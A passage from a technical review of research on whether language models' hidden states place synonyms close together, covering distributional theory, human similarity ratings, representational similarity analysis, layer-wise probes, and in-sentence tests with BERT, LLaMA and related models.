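Zhao and colleagues propose approximating output vectors from which contexts each word can follow, regardless of how often. If "hot" and "cold" could follow exactly the same contexts, their output vectors under this approximation would be as similar as those of perfect synonyms. The theory therefore gives even less reason to expect synonyms to stand out than the count example, where differences in frequency separated "doctor" from "nurse" slightly.

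Zhao and colleagues found the patterns they predicted in a small transformer trained on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. Their theory assumes that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, but vectors in real language models have far fewer. The theory also describes the vectors at the end of very long training. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction in which training moves the vectors than for the distances between them in a large model.

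*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the theory to the order in which a model learns distinctions. It breaks down the table of which words follow which contexts into independent patterns, ranked by how much of the table each explains. In an example built from sentences like "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. In a simplified version of training, the model learns stronger patterns faster. The model would therefore learn broad categories before finer distinctions, and members of one category would share the dimensions it learns first.

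All of this can happen even if similar words never occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, using the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. They counted how often 25,000 words occur together in Wikipedia, then removed every entry that paired two different months. Word vectors computed from the remaining statistics still placed the months in a circle, leaving aside "May", which is ambiguous.

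The missing information came from the other words. For instance, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. Karkada and colleagues also found the circle in the internal representations of large language models, although they tested the removal only on word vectors. The experiment separates appearing in the same passage from appearing among similar words, and the months kept their arrangement when only the second remained. Synonyms could become similar in the same way even if writers never used both in one passage.

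### Can a model recover meaning from text alone?

These theories explain how words with similar distributions come to have similar vectors. Researchers disagree about whether a model can also learn that two expressions mean the same thing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on linguistic form "cannot in principle" learn meaning, which they understood as a relation between language and something outside it. Others replied that people write for a purpose, which leaves traces of meaning in the text. For example, a programmer normally writes a test stating that two expressions are equal only if they are equal.

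In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked what a learner could work out if it could check any such statement of equality. If each expression's meaning stays the same in every context, the learner can work out which expressions mean the same. For each expression, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one equal to it as a label. Expressions with the same label have the same meaning.

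If meanings depend on context, it can be impossible to learn whether two expressions always mean the same. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that test whether a number is below a hidden limit, which may be infinite. A learner that has found the test true for every number up to a million cannot tell an infinite limit from a limit of 1,000,001, so it cannot know whether the test always means the same as "True". The proof does not cover natural languages, though Merrill and colleagues expect these to be harder, if anything. It also counts a single error in any context as failure, so a model could fail by this standard and still recognise most synonyms.

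Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on real networks in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained a model like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on pairs of logical formulas with the same truth value, joined by an equals sign. They then trained a probe to decide from the model's vectors whether two new formulas had the same truth value.

| Training language | Accuracy of the probe |
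|---|---|
| Symbols with fixed meanings | 98.8% |
| Symbols whose meaning the rest of the formula can invert | 79.9% |
| Either language, with an untrained model | about 50% (chance) |

The model learned equivalence from text alone, and context-dependent meanings made this harder but not impossible. But it depended on training text that stated equivalences directly. When Wu and colleagues left out trivial statements in which a formula equals itself, accuracy in the first language fell to chance. English has few sentences like "a doctor is a physician", and even fewer like "a doctor is a doctor".

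The most optimistic result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if it cannot be true unless the other is too, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Swapping "doctor" for "physician" preserves a sentence's truth conditions if the old and new sentences entail each other, so a general test for entailment would also be a test for synonyms. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) derives a test for entailment that uses only the probabilities of texts. The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Sentence x then entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x.

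Merrill and colleagues also proved a version for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief and therefore avoid repeating what they have already conveyed. Both versions require exact probabilities. Estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences would take 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that current models did this well enough.

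In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The scores predicted entailment well above chance on ordinary English sentences, and scores from better language models were generally more accurate. But the relationship was mostly the opposite of what the theory predicted. Sentences entailed by the preceding text were more likely than predicted, evidently because people repeat themselves, summarise and draw conclusions.

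The models' probabilities thus contain information about meaning, but the 2022 proof does not correctly describe how. Merrill and colleagues also cite an erratum to the proof, according to which the theoretical test can mistake rare, nearly contradictory sentences for entailment. This weakness resembles the problem with antonyms.

A positive result from a probe or a test on probabilities doesn't show that synonyms have similar activations. A probe can learn to use a few dimensions and ignore the rest, whereas cosine similarity includes all of them. A probe could therefore detect that two words are equivalent even if their vectors are far apart, although probes of real models have so far done poorly on synonyms.

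### Predictions for each type of pair

If word vectors depend only on the contexts in which words appear, synonyms should have similar vectors, especially when they are similar in frequency and register. The vectors for "camel" and "dromedary" should be less similar than the words' meanings suggest, because the training data contains few examples of "dromedary" and those come from a narrower range of texts.

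Words in the same category should also be close, and so should antonyms. For example, both "hot" and "cold" are plausible after "The soup is too". This effect can be strong in older distributional methods. Accettulli Huber and colleagues cite a finding that the vector for a negated adjective, such as "not hot", was closer to the adjective than to its antonym.

Words that occur together but aren't synonyms should have less similar activations than synonyms. "Cup" is likely after "She drank from the" and "coffee" after "She drank some black", so their relative probabilities change greatly with the context. Their activations should still be more similar than those of unrelated words, because a passage about a café makes both words more likely.

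Long contexts should help a language model separate antonyms from synonyms. If an earlier sentence says that the soup has been standing for an hour, "cold" becomes much more likely than "hot", while context seldom changes the relative probabilities of "doctor" and "physician" as much. The model should therefore place synonyms somewhat closer together than antonyms, because this improves its predictions. Finding such a gap would not show that the model had learned anything beyond how words are distributed.

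## Activation similarity set against human ratings and corpus statistics

If a model's vectors reflect meaning, the word pairs that people rate as most similar should also have the highest cosine similarities. Researchers test this with published lists of rated pairs, and more recently by comparing the similarities among thousands of words at once. The conclusions they can draw about synonyms depend first on what the raters judged.

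### Ratings of similarity and ratings of relatedness

WordSim-353, for years the most widely used list, mixes similarity with relatedness. Raters were asked to score similarity, but the instructions described the top of the scale as "very closely related" words and told them to treat antonyms as similar. They scored "coffee" and "cup" higher than "car" and "train". For MEN, a larger list, raters were asked to judge relatedness. They compared each pair with 50 others, and the pair's score is the number of times they chose it as the more related. MTurk-771 also measures mainly relatedness. Hill and colleagues quote scores of 6.8 for "coffee" and "cup" and 7.7 for "movie" and "theater" as typical of lists like WordSim-353 and MEN.

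SimLex-999 is a set of 999 word pairs designed to measure similarity alone. Its raters were 500 native English speakers, and about 50 of them rated each pair. Their instructions gave "cup" and "mug" as synonyms, "alligator" and "crocodile" as near-synonyms, and "car" and "tyre" as words that are related but not similar. Of the pairs, 900 come from free-association data and the rest are random combinations. The table shows some of the results, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

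| Pair | Association | Rated similarity |
|---|---|---|
| student / pupil | 6.80 | 9.40 |
| attention / awareness | 0.10 | 8.73 |
| win / dominate | 0.41 | 5.68 |
| leave / enter | 2.16 | 1.38 |
| smart / dumb | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| dirty / narrow | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Human raters in SimLex-999 score antonyms almost as low as unrelated words. This makes the dataset hard for a model that relies on the contexts words appear in, since antonyms share contexts. To do well, a model has to score synonyms as more similar than antonyms, and "cup" and "mug" as more similar than "coffee" and "cup".

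The instructions given to raters strongly affect their scores. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, the average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the old ones for similar pairs, and only 0.38 for pairs that were related but not similar.

### From static vectors to BERT

Researchers usually compare a model with a list by ranking the pairs once by human rating and once by cosine, then calculating how well the two rankings agree. The result, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

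The static vectors and count-based models that Hill and colleagues tested scored only 0.10 to 0.41 on SimLex-999 but did better on WordSim-353 and MEN. One model, whose developers had reported a score of 0.71 on WordSim-353, scored lowest on SimLex-999. The neural models also did worse on the most strongly associated third of the SimLex-999 pairs than on the whole list. Hill and colleagues suggest that frequent co-occurrence leads models to overestimate the similarity of pairs like "coffee" and "cup".

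However, models can get better at similarity from text alone. Hill and colleagues also tested word2vec-style vectors trained on grammatical relations, such as which nouns are the object of "drink", instead of on all neighbouring words. These vectors scored higher, especially on strongly associated pairs. Grammatical relations are still distributional information, but they capture more closely which words can replace each other. A high score on SimLex-999 can therefore mean that a model has learned finer distributional distinctions.

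BERT has 12 layers and produces a new vector each time a word occurs, so researchers had to choose which vector to test. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, combined the vectors from many occurrences of a word into one. Using many contexts substantially improved results on tests of the vectors themselves across five models of that period.

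Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, gave each word several vectors, each representing a group of its occurrences. They found that BERT's layer 7 (the eighth of 12, counting from 0) best approximated similarity, while the final layer approximated relatedness. Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, ranked synonyms against other candidates and also got the best results at the eighth layer, though the layers differed little. A synonym came first in 36.7% of sentences at the eighth layer, 33.5% at the first and 35.1% at the last.

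These results show that the same model can look more like a model of similarity at one layer and more like a model of relatedness at another, so it is risky to judge a model by its last layer alone.

### Concept vectors from definitions

The strongest result for similarity in a large model comes from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The table shows how well similarity scores from LLaMA3-70B and from fastText's static vectors correlate with people's ratings.

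| Vectors and similarity measure | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MTurk-771 (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, cosine | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| LLaMA3-70B, rank correlation | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| fastText | 0.464 | 0.753 |

BERT scored 0.581 on SimLex-999 using vectors from its best layer, averaged over all of a word's occurrences in a large collection of text. Measured by cosine, the large model did much better than BERT and fastText on similarity but worse than fastText on relatedness.

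Cosine between these vectors correlates highly with relatedness (0.668), so Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that cosine captures "genuine semantic similarity instead of relatedness." The contrast also depends on the measure. When they ranked the numbers in each vector and correlated the ranks instead of using cosine, the same vectors matched fastText on relatedness too.

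The figure of 0.705 is higher than the average agreement between two SimLex-999 raters, which is 0.67. This doesn't show that the model judges similarity better than people do, because its scores are compared with an average over many raters, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. On WordSim-353, for example, two raters agree at 0.61 on average, but one rater agrees with the average of the others at 0.76.

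A second test ranks the models in the same order. People saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The large model's vectors predicted 52.4% of these choices, and fastText's predicted 43.5%. Guessing would get 33.3% right, and the upper limit is about 67.7% because people don't always agree with each other. The large model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture.

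#### Why these vectors may not describe a word in ordinary text

Xu and colleagues took each word's vector from a prompt containing its definition rather than from the word itself. The prompt gave a series of worked examples, each consisting of a definition, an arrow and the word defined, followed by a new definition and an arrow. For instance, it might end with "Earth's natural satellite ⇒", which the model would have to complete with "moon". The vector is the second-to-last layer's hidden state at the final arrow. They chose this method because a word like "bat" is ambiguous, whereas a definition picks out one meaning.

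The vector reflects what the model has computed from a definition just before naming the concept, rather than its activations for "student" or "pupil" in a sentence, so the method doesn't test whether synonyms produce similar activations. Because the hidden state at the arrow is also close to the model's next-word prediction, the mathematics of next-word prediction implies that two definitions leading to the same predictions should have similar vectors.

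The definitions may also reveal which words are synonyms. For SimLex-999, the worked examples came from WordNet, which has one definition for each set of synonyms, so "student" and "pupil" share a definition. If the definitions of the rated words also came from WordNet, the model would have received the same text for some synonym pairs and produced identical vectors. Those vectors would then match because WordNet's editors had grouped the words as synonyms, rather than because of anything the model had learned about them.

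This problem can't explain the whole result, because many pairs in SimLex-999 have intermediate or low ratings and different definitions. The study is good evidence that a large model can arrange defined concepts much as people do, but weaker evidence that synonyms produce similar activations in ordinary reading. Xu and colleagues note that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate text.

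### Comparing whole vocabularies

Human ratings cover only a few hundred or a few thousand pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare the arrangement of a whole vocabulary in two spaces, even if the vectors have different lengths. It takes two steps. The first is to calculate the similarity of every pair of words within each space. The second is to correlate the two lists of similarities:

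r = Σ (aᵢⱼ − ā)(bᵢⱼ − b̄) / √[Σ (aᵢⱼ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢⱼ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢⱼ is the similarity of words i and j in the first space, bᵢⱼ is their similarity in the second, ā and b̄ are the averages, and each sum runs over all pairs. Suppose "car" and "automobile" have a similarity of 0.8 in the first space, and each has a similarity of 0.5 with "petrol". In the second space, the same three similarities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. Every similarity is lower in the second space, but the correlation is still 0.98 because both spaces place the synonyms closest together.

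Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, used RSA to find out how closely a model's hidden states match its own answers to questions about words. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all of them trained to follow instructions, on 5,000 common English nouns. The models completed over 17.5 million trials of two tasks:

- In forced choice, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 trials, every other noun in the vocabulary appeared once as a candidate.
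- In free association, the model saw a noun and produced five words that it brought to mind. Each model did this 126 times per noun.

For each task, Schiekiera and colleagues counted how often each noun led to each answer. They weighted the counts by pointwise mutual information, set negative values to zero, and calculated the cosine between the weighted counts for each pair of nouns. Two nouns are similar by this measure if they lead to the same answers, so "doctor" and "physician" could score high even if neither was ever an answer to the other.

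They obtained each noun's hidden states in four ways. One averaged them over 50 sentences from the web. The other three each used a single prompt: the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", the forced-choice instructions without the candidates, or the free-association instructions. After subtracting the average vector, they compared the cosines between hidden states in every layer with five sets of similarities.

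| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| fastText vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT vectors | 0.11 |

These are averages over the eight models, all layers and the four ways of obtaining vectors, and the results behind them vary widely. With forced choice, for instance, the average across layers was 0.55 for Google's gemma-2-9b when the hidden states came from the forced-choice prompt, but only 0.08 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B when they came from web sentences.

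FastText records only part of the statistics of text, in 300 numbers per word, so its low figure doesn't show that the models have gone far beyond the statistics of their training text. The high agreement among the eight models would be expected if they had learned the same finer patterns from similar text, but also if they had all learned what the words mean, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Part of the agreement also depends on the prompt, since it was about 0.8 when all the models read the nouns in the same short prompt and 0.57 when the vectors came from web sentences.

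The figure for BERT is probably lower than the model can achieve. Schiekiera and colleagues took its vectors from the final layer and used a single short prompt, whereas the earlier studies had found more information about similarity in the eighth layer and better results from combining many contexts.

### Why forced choice matched better than free association

Forced choice matched the hidden states much better than free association did. There are several reasons not to treat this as evidence that activations follow meaning more closely than co-occurrence. It would support that claim if forced choice measured similarity and free association measured association.

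Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the density of the data. In forced choice, each noun had about 610 different usable answers, all from the same list of 5,000 words. Two nouns with nothing in common would still share about 74 answers by chance (610 × 610 / 5,000), so the cosines can vary gradually even among weakly related nouns. In free association, each noun led to only 22 different answers on average, out of more than 18,000 that each model typically used. Many pairs of nouns would share no answers, and their similarity would be zero whether they were slightly related or unrelated.

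Two other findings support this explanation. When Schiekiera and colleagues compressed the free-association data into fewer dimensions, which reduces the problem of missing overlaps, the data matched the hidden states better. The gap between forced choice and free association also almost disappeared among the closest words. Of the nouns' five nearest neighbours in the hidden states, 20% were also among their five nearest neighbours in the forced-choice answers, and 18% were in the free-association answers.

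Density may not be the whole explanation. The gap was about 0.3 for nouns about thinking and feeling, but only about 0.1 for foods. Perhaps abstract nouns lead to more scattered associations, which would make the data even sparser, but Schiekiera and colleagues did not test this.

The forced-choice task also doesn't separate similarity from relatedness. The instructions are to pick the words that are "most similar or closely related", and in the worked example the correct answers for "dog" are "cat", which is similar, and "leash", which is only related. Because the candidates were random, nearly all trials included no synonym. The model then had to pick the two least unrelated words, such as two other animals for "dog", so the data mostly reflect broad categories and topics.

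Free association isn't a pure measure of co-occurrence either. Schiekiera and colleagues measured whether two nouns lead to the same answers, not whether "camel" leads to "desert". "Camel" and "dromedary" could both lead to "desert" and "hump" and so count as highly similar. The two tasks therefore measure more similar relations than their names suggest. A clearer test would offer the model both a synonym and a related word in the same trial and ask which one means the same as the target word.

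### The weight of synonyms in a large vocabulary

Even a high correlation over a whole vocabulary would be little evidence about synonyms, because they make up so few of the pairs. A list of 5,000 nouns has about 12.5 million pairs. If every noun had two synonyms in the list, 5,000 of those pairs, or 0.04%, would be synonyms. Schiekiera and colleagues estimated their correlations from a sample of 500,000 pairs, which at that rate would contain about 200 synonym pairs.

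A rough calculation shows that a model could fail completely on synonyms without noticeably changing the correlation. A correlation is the average product of the two similarities, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Synonym pairs make up 0.0004 of all pairs, so if they were all five standard deviations above the mean in both spaces, they would contribute 0.0004 × 5 × 5, or 0.01, to the correlation. If a model instead gave every synonym pair only average similarity, a correlation of 0.43 would fall to about 0.42.

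The overlap among nearest neighbours is more informative, since a word's synonyms should be among its closest neighbours if the model represents their shared meaning. Here the comparison looks quite different from the one based on correlations:

| Source of the similarities | Overlap among the five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 51% |
| Forced choice | 20% |
| Free association | 18% |
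| BERT | 16% |
| fastText | 15% |

The model's own answers are only slightly ahead of fastText and BERT, and a 20% overlap is one neighbour in five. Schiekiera and colleagues also did not separate synonyms from antonyms or members of the same category, so the neighbours could be any of these. SimLex-999 has a much higher proportion of similar pairs, which makes it better suited to the question. But its single correlation doesn't show whether a model improved by moving synonyms together or by moving pairs like "coffee" and "cup" apart.

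### Where in the network word meaning is most readable

All these results depend on the layer. An average over layers, such as the one in Schiekiera and colleagues' table, may include many layers where word meaning is hard to detect.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, looked for 58 properties of words in ten models, five related to BERT and five that generate text. The properties included how common a word is, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. For each property and layer, they trained a probe to predict the value from the hidden state. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on shuffled values, to remove any success that didn't depend on the property.

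No property was most readable in the final layer of any model. In the models that generate text, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network, probably because the last layers prepare to predict the next word, which makes information about the current word harder to read with a simple probe. Properties peaked in a fairly consistent order, with frequency most readable in earlier layers and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones.

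Earlier studies seemed to conflict. Those on BERT-type models reported a gradual progression from surface features to meaning, while work on generative models, including a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, found that meaning was most readable in the middle layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that each pattern occurs in a different type of model. They also found large differences between models of the same type.

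Synonyms that differ in frequency, such as "camel" and "dromedary", might have less similar activations in early layers, where frequency is easy to read, than in later ones. The probes can't confirm this because they predict one property of one word at a time rather than comparing pairs.

#### How the choice of prompt or sentences moves the peak

The best layer also depends on how researchers obtain the vectors. Schiekiera and colleagues found that vectors from any of the three prompts best matched forced choice at about 30% of the network's depth, while averages over web sentences best matched it at about 72%. In a 32-layer model, those depths are roughly layers 10 and 23. A researcher who measured only one layer could reach opposite conclusions about two methods, or about two models tested in different ways.

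The fixed prompt puts the same text before every noun, so any difference between two hidden states at the noun's position must come from the nouns. Web sentences differ from noun to noun, and a hidden state also carries information about the preceding text. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over sentences mixes a word's senses and topics and weakens the signal from the word itself.

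Averaging over sentences could also bias a comparison between synonyms and words that share contexts. "Doctor" and "nurse" tend to occur in sentences about hospitals, so their averaged vectors might be similar partly because the researcher's sample sentences are similar. If this effect were strong, one might expect averaged vectors to agree more with fastText, which is built from contexts, but they agreed less (0.15, compared with 0.21 for the prompts). These data show no direct sign of the effect, though noise from using only 50 sentences could hide it.

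Results differ on whether averaging a word's activations over sentences helps. Tikhomirova and Wulff got their best results from averages over 50 sentences, slightly ahead of a fixed question about the word's meaning and clearly ahead of the word on its own. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, averages gave the weakest match with forced choice, at 0.35 compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the prompts. The two findings are compatible because Tikhomirova and Wulff used a probe, which can filter out what the sentences add, while Schiekiera and colleagues used cosine similarity, which can't.

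Averaging has a further drawback for synonyms, because words are often synonyms in only one of their senses. When Ferret averaged BERT's vectors over ten sentences per word and used them to re-rank the nearest neighbours from a static model, a synonym came first for 20% to 22% of words, depending on the layer, compared with 18.6% in the static model's own ranking. Synonyms stood out much more clearly when Ferret compared BERT's vectors for words in a single sentence, where the context showed which sense was meant.

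## Tests on words in sentences

Comparing words in sentences settles which sense is meant, but it brings a new difficulty, because each word's hidden state also reflects its surroundings.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a hidden state is the sum of a word part of length 1 and a context part of length 2, and that any two different parts are perpendicular. Two unrelated words in the same sentence share only the context part, so their cosine similarity is 2² / (1² + 2²) = 0.8. The same word in two unrelated sentences shares only the word part, so the cosine similarity is 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2.

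Context has a large effect in real models too. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, had a language model write sentences using each of 1,200 words, then measured the angles between each word's final-layer vectors. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, the angle between a word's vectors averaged 39 degrees (a cosine of about 0.78) between a sentence and its paraphrases, and 56 degrees (about 0.56) between sentences that used different senses of the word. A fair comparison of synonyms therefore has to control for context, either by putting every word in the same sentence or by taking every word from a different one.

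### Coach, bus and bicycle

Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, built sets of sentences around words with two unrelated meanings, such as "coach". For the vehicle sense, three of the sentences differ in a single word:

- We're going to the airport by coach.
- We're going to the airport by bus.
- We're going to the airport by bicycle.

A model passes if the two synonyms are closer to each other than either is to the third word:

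cos(coach, bus) > cos(coach, bicycle) and cos(coach, bus) > cos(bus, bicycle)

This comparison is demanding because a bicycle is also a vehicle and the word fits the same sentence. BERT passed on 44% of the 68 English triples of this kind, and fastText's static vectors passed on 57%. Averaged over English, Spanish, Portuguese and Galician, the rates were 42% for BERT and 64% for fastText. Garcia concluded that BERT relies so heavily on the surrounding text that it misrepresents words with different meanings when they occur in similar sentences.

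Cao and colleagues describe this test as requiring only the first inequality, which makes a pass rate below half look worse than guessing. A model actually has to satisfy both inequalities, so random vectors would pass about a third of the time, and BERT did somewhat better than that.

Some triples are harder than the airport example. The third word always shares its sentence with at least one of the synonyms, but the other synonym may come from a different sentence. For example, "match" and "stadium" both complete "He was watching a football…", while "game" comes from a sentence about two halves of 45 minutes. The shared sentence makes BERT's vectors for "match" and "stadium" more similar, but "match" and "game" have no shared sentence to do the same. Static vectors don't have this problem because they don't depend on the sentence. BERT's failures on such triples show how strongly context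 affects its vectors, but not how far apart the synonyms would be in matching sentences.

In another of Garcia's tests, all three words came from different sentences, and the rival to the synonym was the same word in its other sense. A model had to place "coach" the vehicle closer to "bus" than to "coach" the trainer. English BERT managed this in 76% of cases and fastText in 3%, since a static vector is identical for both senses. BERT models for the other three languages reached only 29% to 41%. Meaning can thus outweigh spelling in a model's vectors, though not reliably. (*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) takes up the contrast between shared words and shared meanings in a study of neurons.)

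BERT has far fewer parameters than current models, so Garcia's percentages are mainly of historical interest. The closest follow-up studies changed the test design instead of running the same triples on larger models.

### Swapping one word and keeping the rest

In *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024) took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have labelled each word with its WordNet sense. They replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym, an antonym, a more general word (a hypernym, such as "fruit" for "banana") or a random word, and kept the rest of the sentence the same. The labels ensured that each replacement matched the sense used in the sentence. The researchers then measured the cosine distance between the original word's vector and the replacement's. The nouns alone provided 1,277 examples.

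Periti and colleagues tested BERT and two multilingual models of the same type. To make layers comparable, they divided each distance by the average distance for random replacements in that layer, so a score of 1 means as far away as a random word. Synonyms and antonyms of nouns, adjectives and adverbs scored about 0.6 to 0.8 in the first layer, then fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. In the later layers, synonyms were closer than antonyms for nouns and adjectives, but not for adverbs.

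This result counts against the most pessimistic reading of Garcia, because synonyms came closest even when the surrounding words were held constant. But they were closer than antonyms by at most about a tenth of the distance to a random word, and noun hypernyms were farther away than antonyms in every layer. Replacing a word with its hypernym, such as "banana" with "fruit", usually leaves a sentence true, while replacing it with an antonym usually makes it false. If the vectors reflected truth conditions, hypernyms should have come closer than antonyms. The order fits better with the idea that words are close when they can fill the same position. Many WordNet hypernyms are also stiff or technical, which may have added to their distance.

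Mahajan and colleagues provide comparable but indirect evidence from larger models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym or an antonym and measured how much the vector of a later word turned. In LLaMA3, it turned by 15.3 degrees with the synonym and 22.9 degrees with the antonym. The antonym had the larger effect in all five large models they tested, by 6.6 to 8.6 degrees.

The theory of next-word prediction leads to the same expectation, since an antonym changes what is likely to follow more than a synonym does. The result therefore suggests that large models treat synonyms as more interchangeable than antonyms when processing the text that follows. It doesn't show how similar the vectors of the swapped words are, and the test didn't include other members of the same category for comparison.

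### Six relations between nouns

Cao and colleagues used the other control method, taking each word from a different sentence. They asked whether a probe can work out from two hidden states how the words are related, rather than the narrower question of which words are closest.

Cao and colleagues took nouns from SemCor and the relations between them from WordNet. They removed pairs in which both words were forms of the same word, such as "bird" and "birds". They also removed pairs from the same sentence, because occurring together could reveal the relation. This left about 2.7 million pairs of occurrences, including 194,674 pairs of synonyms and 500,000 pairs of unrelated words.

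For each relation r, the probe learns a table of weights W_r and calculates a score from the vectors e_w and e_v of the two words:

z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

The softmax turns the scores for all the relations into probabilities, and the probe's answer is the relation with the highest probability. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each vector separately. If W_r has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the numerator of their cosine similarity. Other values of W_r let the probe give more weight to some dimensions or combine different dimensions of the two vectors.

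Cao and colleagues divided the vocabulary, rather than the pairs, into training and test sets, so that a probe could not do well by memorising which words tend to appear in which relations. If "body" and "leg" appear in training, no test pair contains either word, in the singular or the plural. They used four-fold cross-validation, which tests on each part of the vocabulary in turn, and repeated it ten times with different divisions.

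A probe can also raise its score by learning which relations are common. To measure this effect, Cao and colleagues trained a second probe on random numbers in place of the hidden states and subtracted its score from the real probe's. The table shows the resulting differences in F1, a score that combines the share of a relation's pairs that the probe finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

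| Relation of the second word to the first | Example | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym (more general) | robin / bird | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym (more specific) | bird / robin | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonym (the whole) | leg / body | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronym (a part) | body / leg | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | car / automobile | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
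| Antonym | day / night | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | cat / agreement | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

ModernBERT is a recent BERT-style model, and LLaDA is a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds. LLaMA-3.1-8B processes text from left to right. None of the three scored much better on synonyms than fastText, even though fastText doesn't use the surrounding sentence.

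The rarity of synonyms in the data doesn't fully explain the low score. Holonym pairs were slightly rarer, at 186,536, and LLaMA scored 0.27 on them. But in relations like these, one word is more general than the other or names the larger object, and a probe can pick up some of that from each word separately. Synonyms don't differ in this way, so the probe has to rely on how the two vectors match.

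### Removing the word or its context

Cao and colleagues also asked how much of each score depends on the word itself and how much on its surroundings. They removed one or the other from the vectors and trained new probes on what was left.

In ModernBERT and LLaDA, a mask can replace the word, so the vector at the mask reflects only the surrounding text. LLaMA has no mask, so Cao and colleagues used the hidden state of the preceding token, which the model computes before it reaches the word.

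To remove the context, they altered the attention mechanism in two ways. In one version, each token attends only to itself, so it receives no information from the rest of the sentence. In the other, each token attends equally to all the tokens available to it, so the model can't give more weight to the relevant ones. The table shows the average change in F1 for two of the relations.

| Model | Synonyms, word removed | Synonyms, context removed | Hypernyms, word removed | Hypernyms, context removed |
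|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| LLaDA | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.06 |

LLaMA's vectors depend more on the word, while those of the other two models depend more on the context. The paper's tables and abstract agree on this, though one passage states the reverse. For synonyms, the differences are small because the values were already low.

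LLaMA predicts the next word from its final hidden state at the preceding token, so when the word itself is removed, this vector represents which words would fit. Masking the word in ModernBERT has a similar effect. These vectors come close to representing only shared context. Results from removing the context and keeping the word are harder to interpret. No model was trained with uniform attention or with tokens that attend only to themselves, so part of the loss may come from general disruption rather than from the missing context.

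### Do low scores on synonyms refute the distributional hypothesis?

Cao and colleagues present the result for synonyms as evidence against the distributional hypothesis. They argue that if similar distributions correspond to similar meanings, a model that learns distributions should be able to identify synonyms.

But the probe had to tell synonyms from other relations, and it could fail at this even if synonyms were very close. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 for every synonym or hypernym pair and 0.1 for every unrelated pair. A probe that relied on closeness would easily recognise unrelated pairs but fail to separate synonyms from hypernyms. The actual F1 scores, highest for unrelated pairs and low for synonyms, fit this explanation. They also fit the possibility that synonyms are scattered, since F1 scores don't show which relations the probe confused synonyms with.

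A further result shows that the probe learned no usable rule for identifying synonyms by their closeness. Such a rule would give the same answer whichever word came first, but when Cao and colleagues swapped the order, the LLaMA probe recognised only 3% of synonym pairs in both orders. Synonyms may not be especially close, or other related words may be equally close, so that the rule doesn't help. Comparing the average cosines for each relation would help to decide between these explanations.

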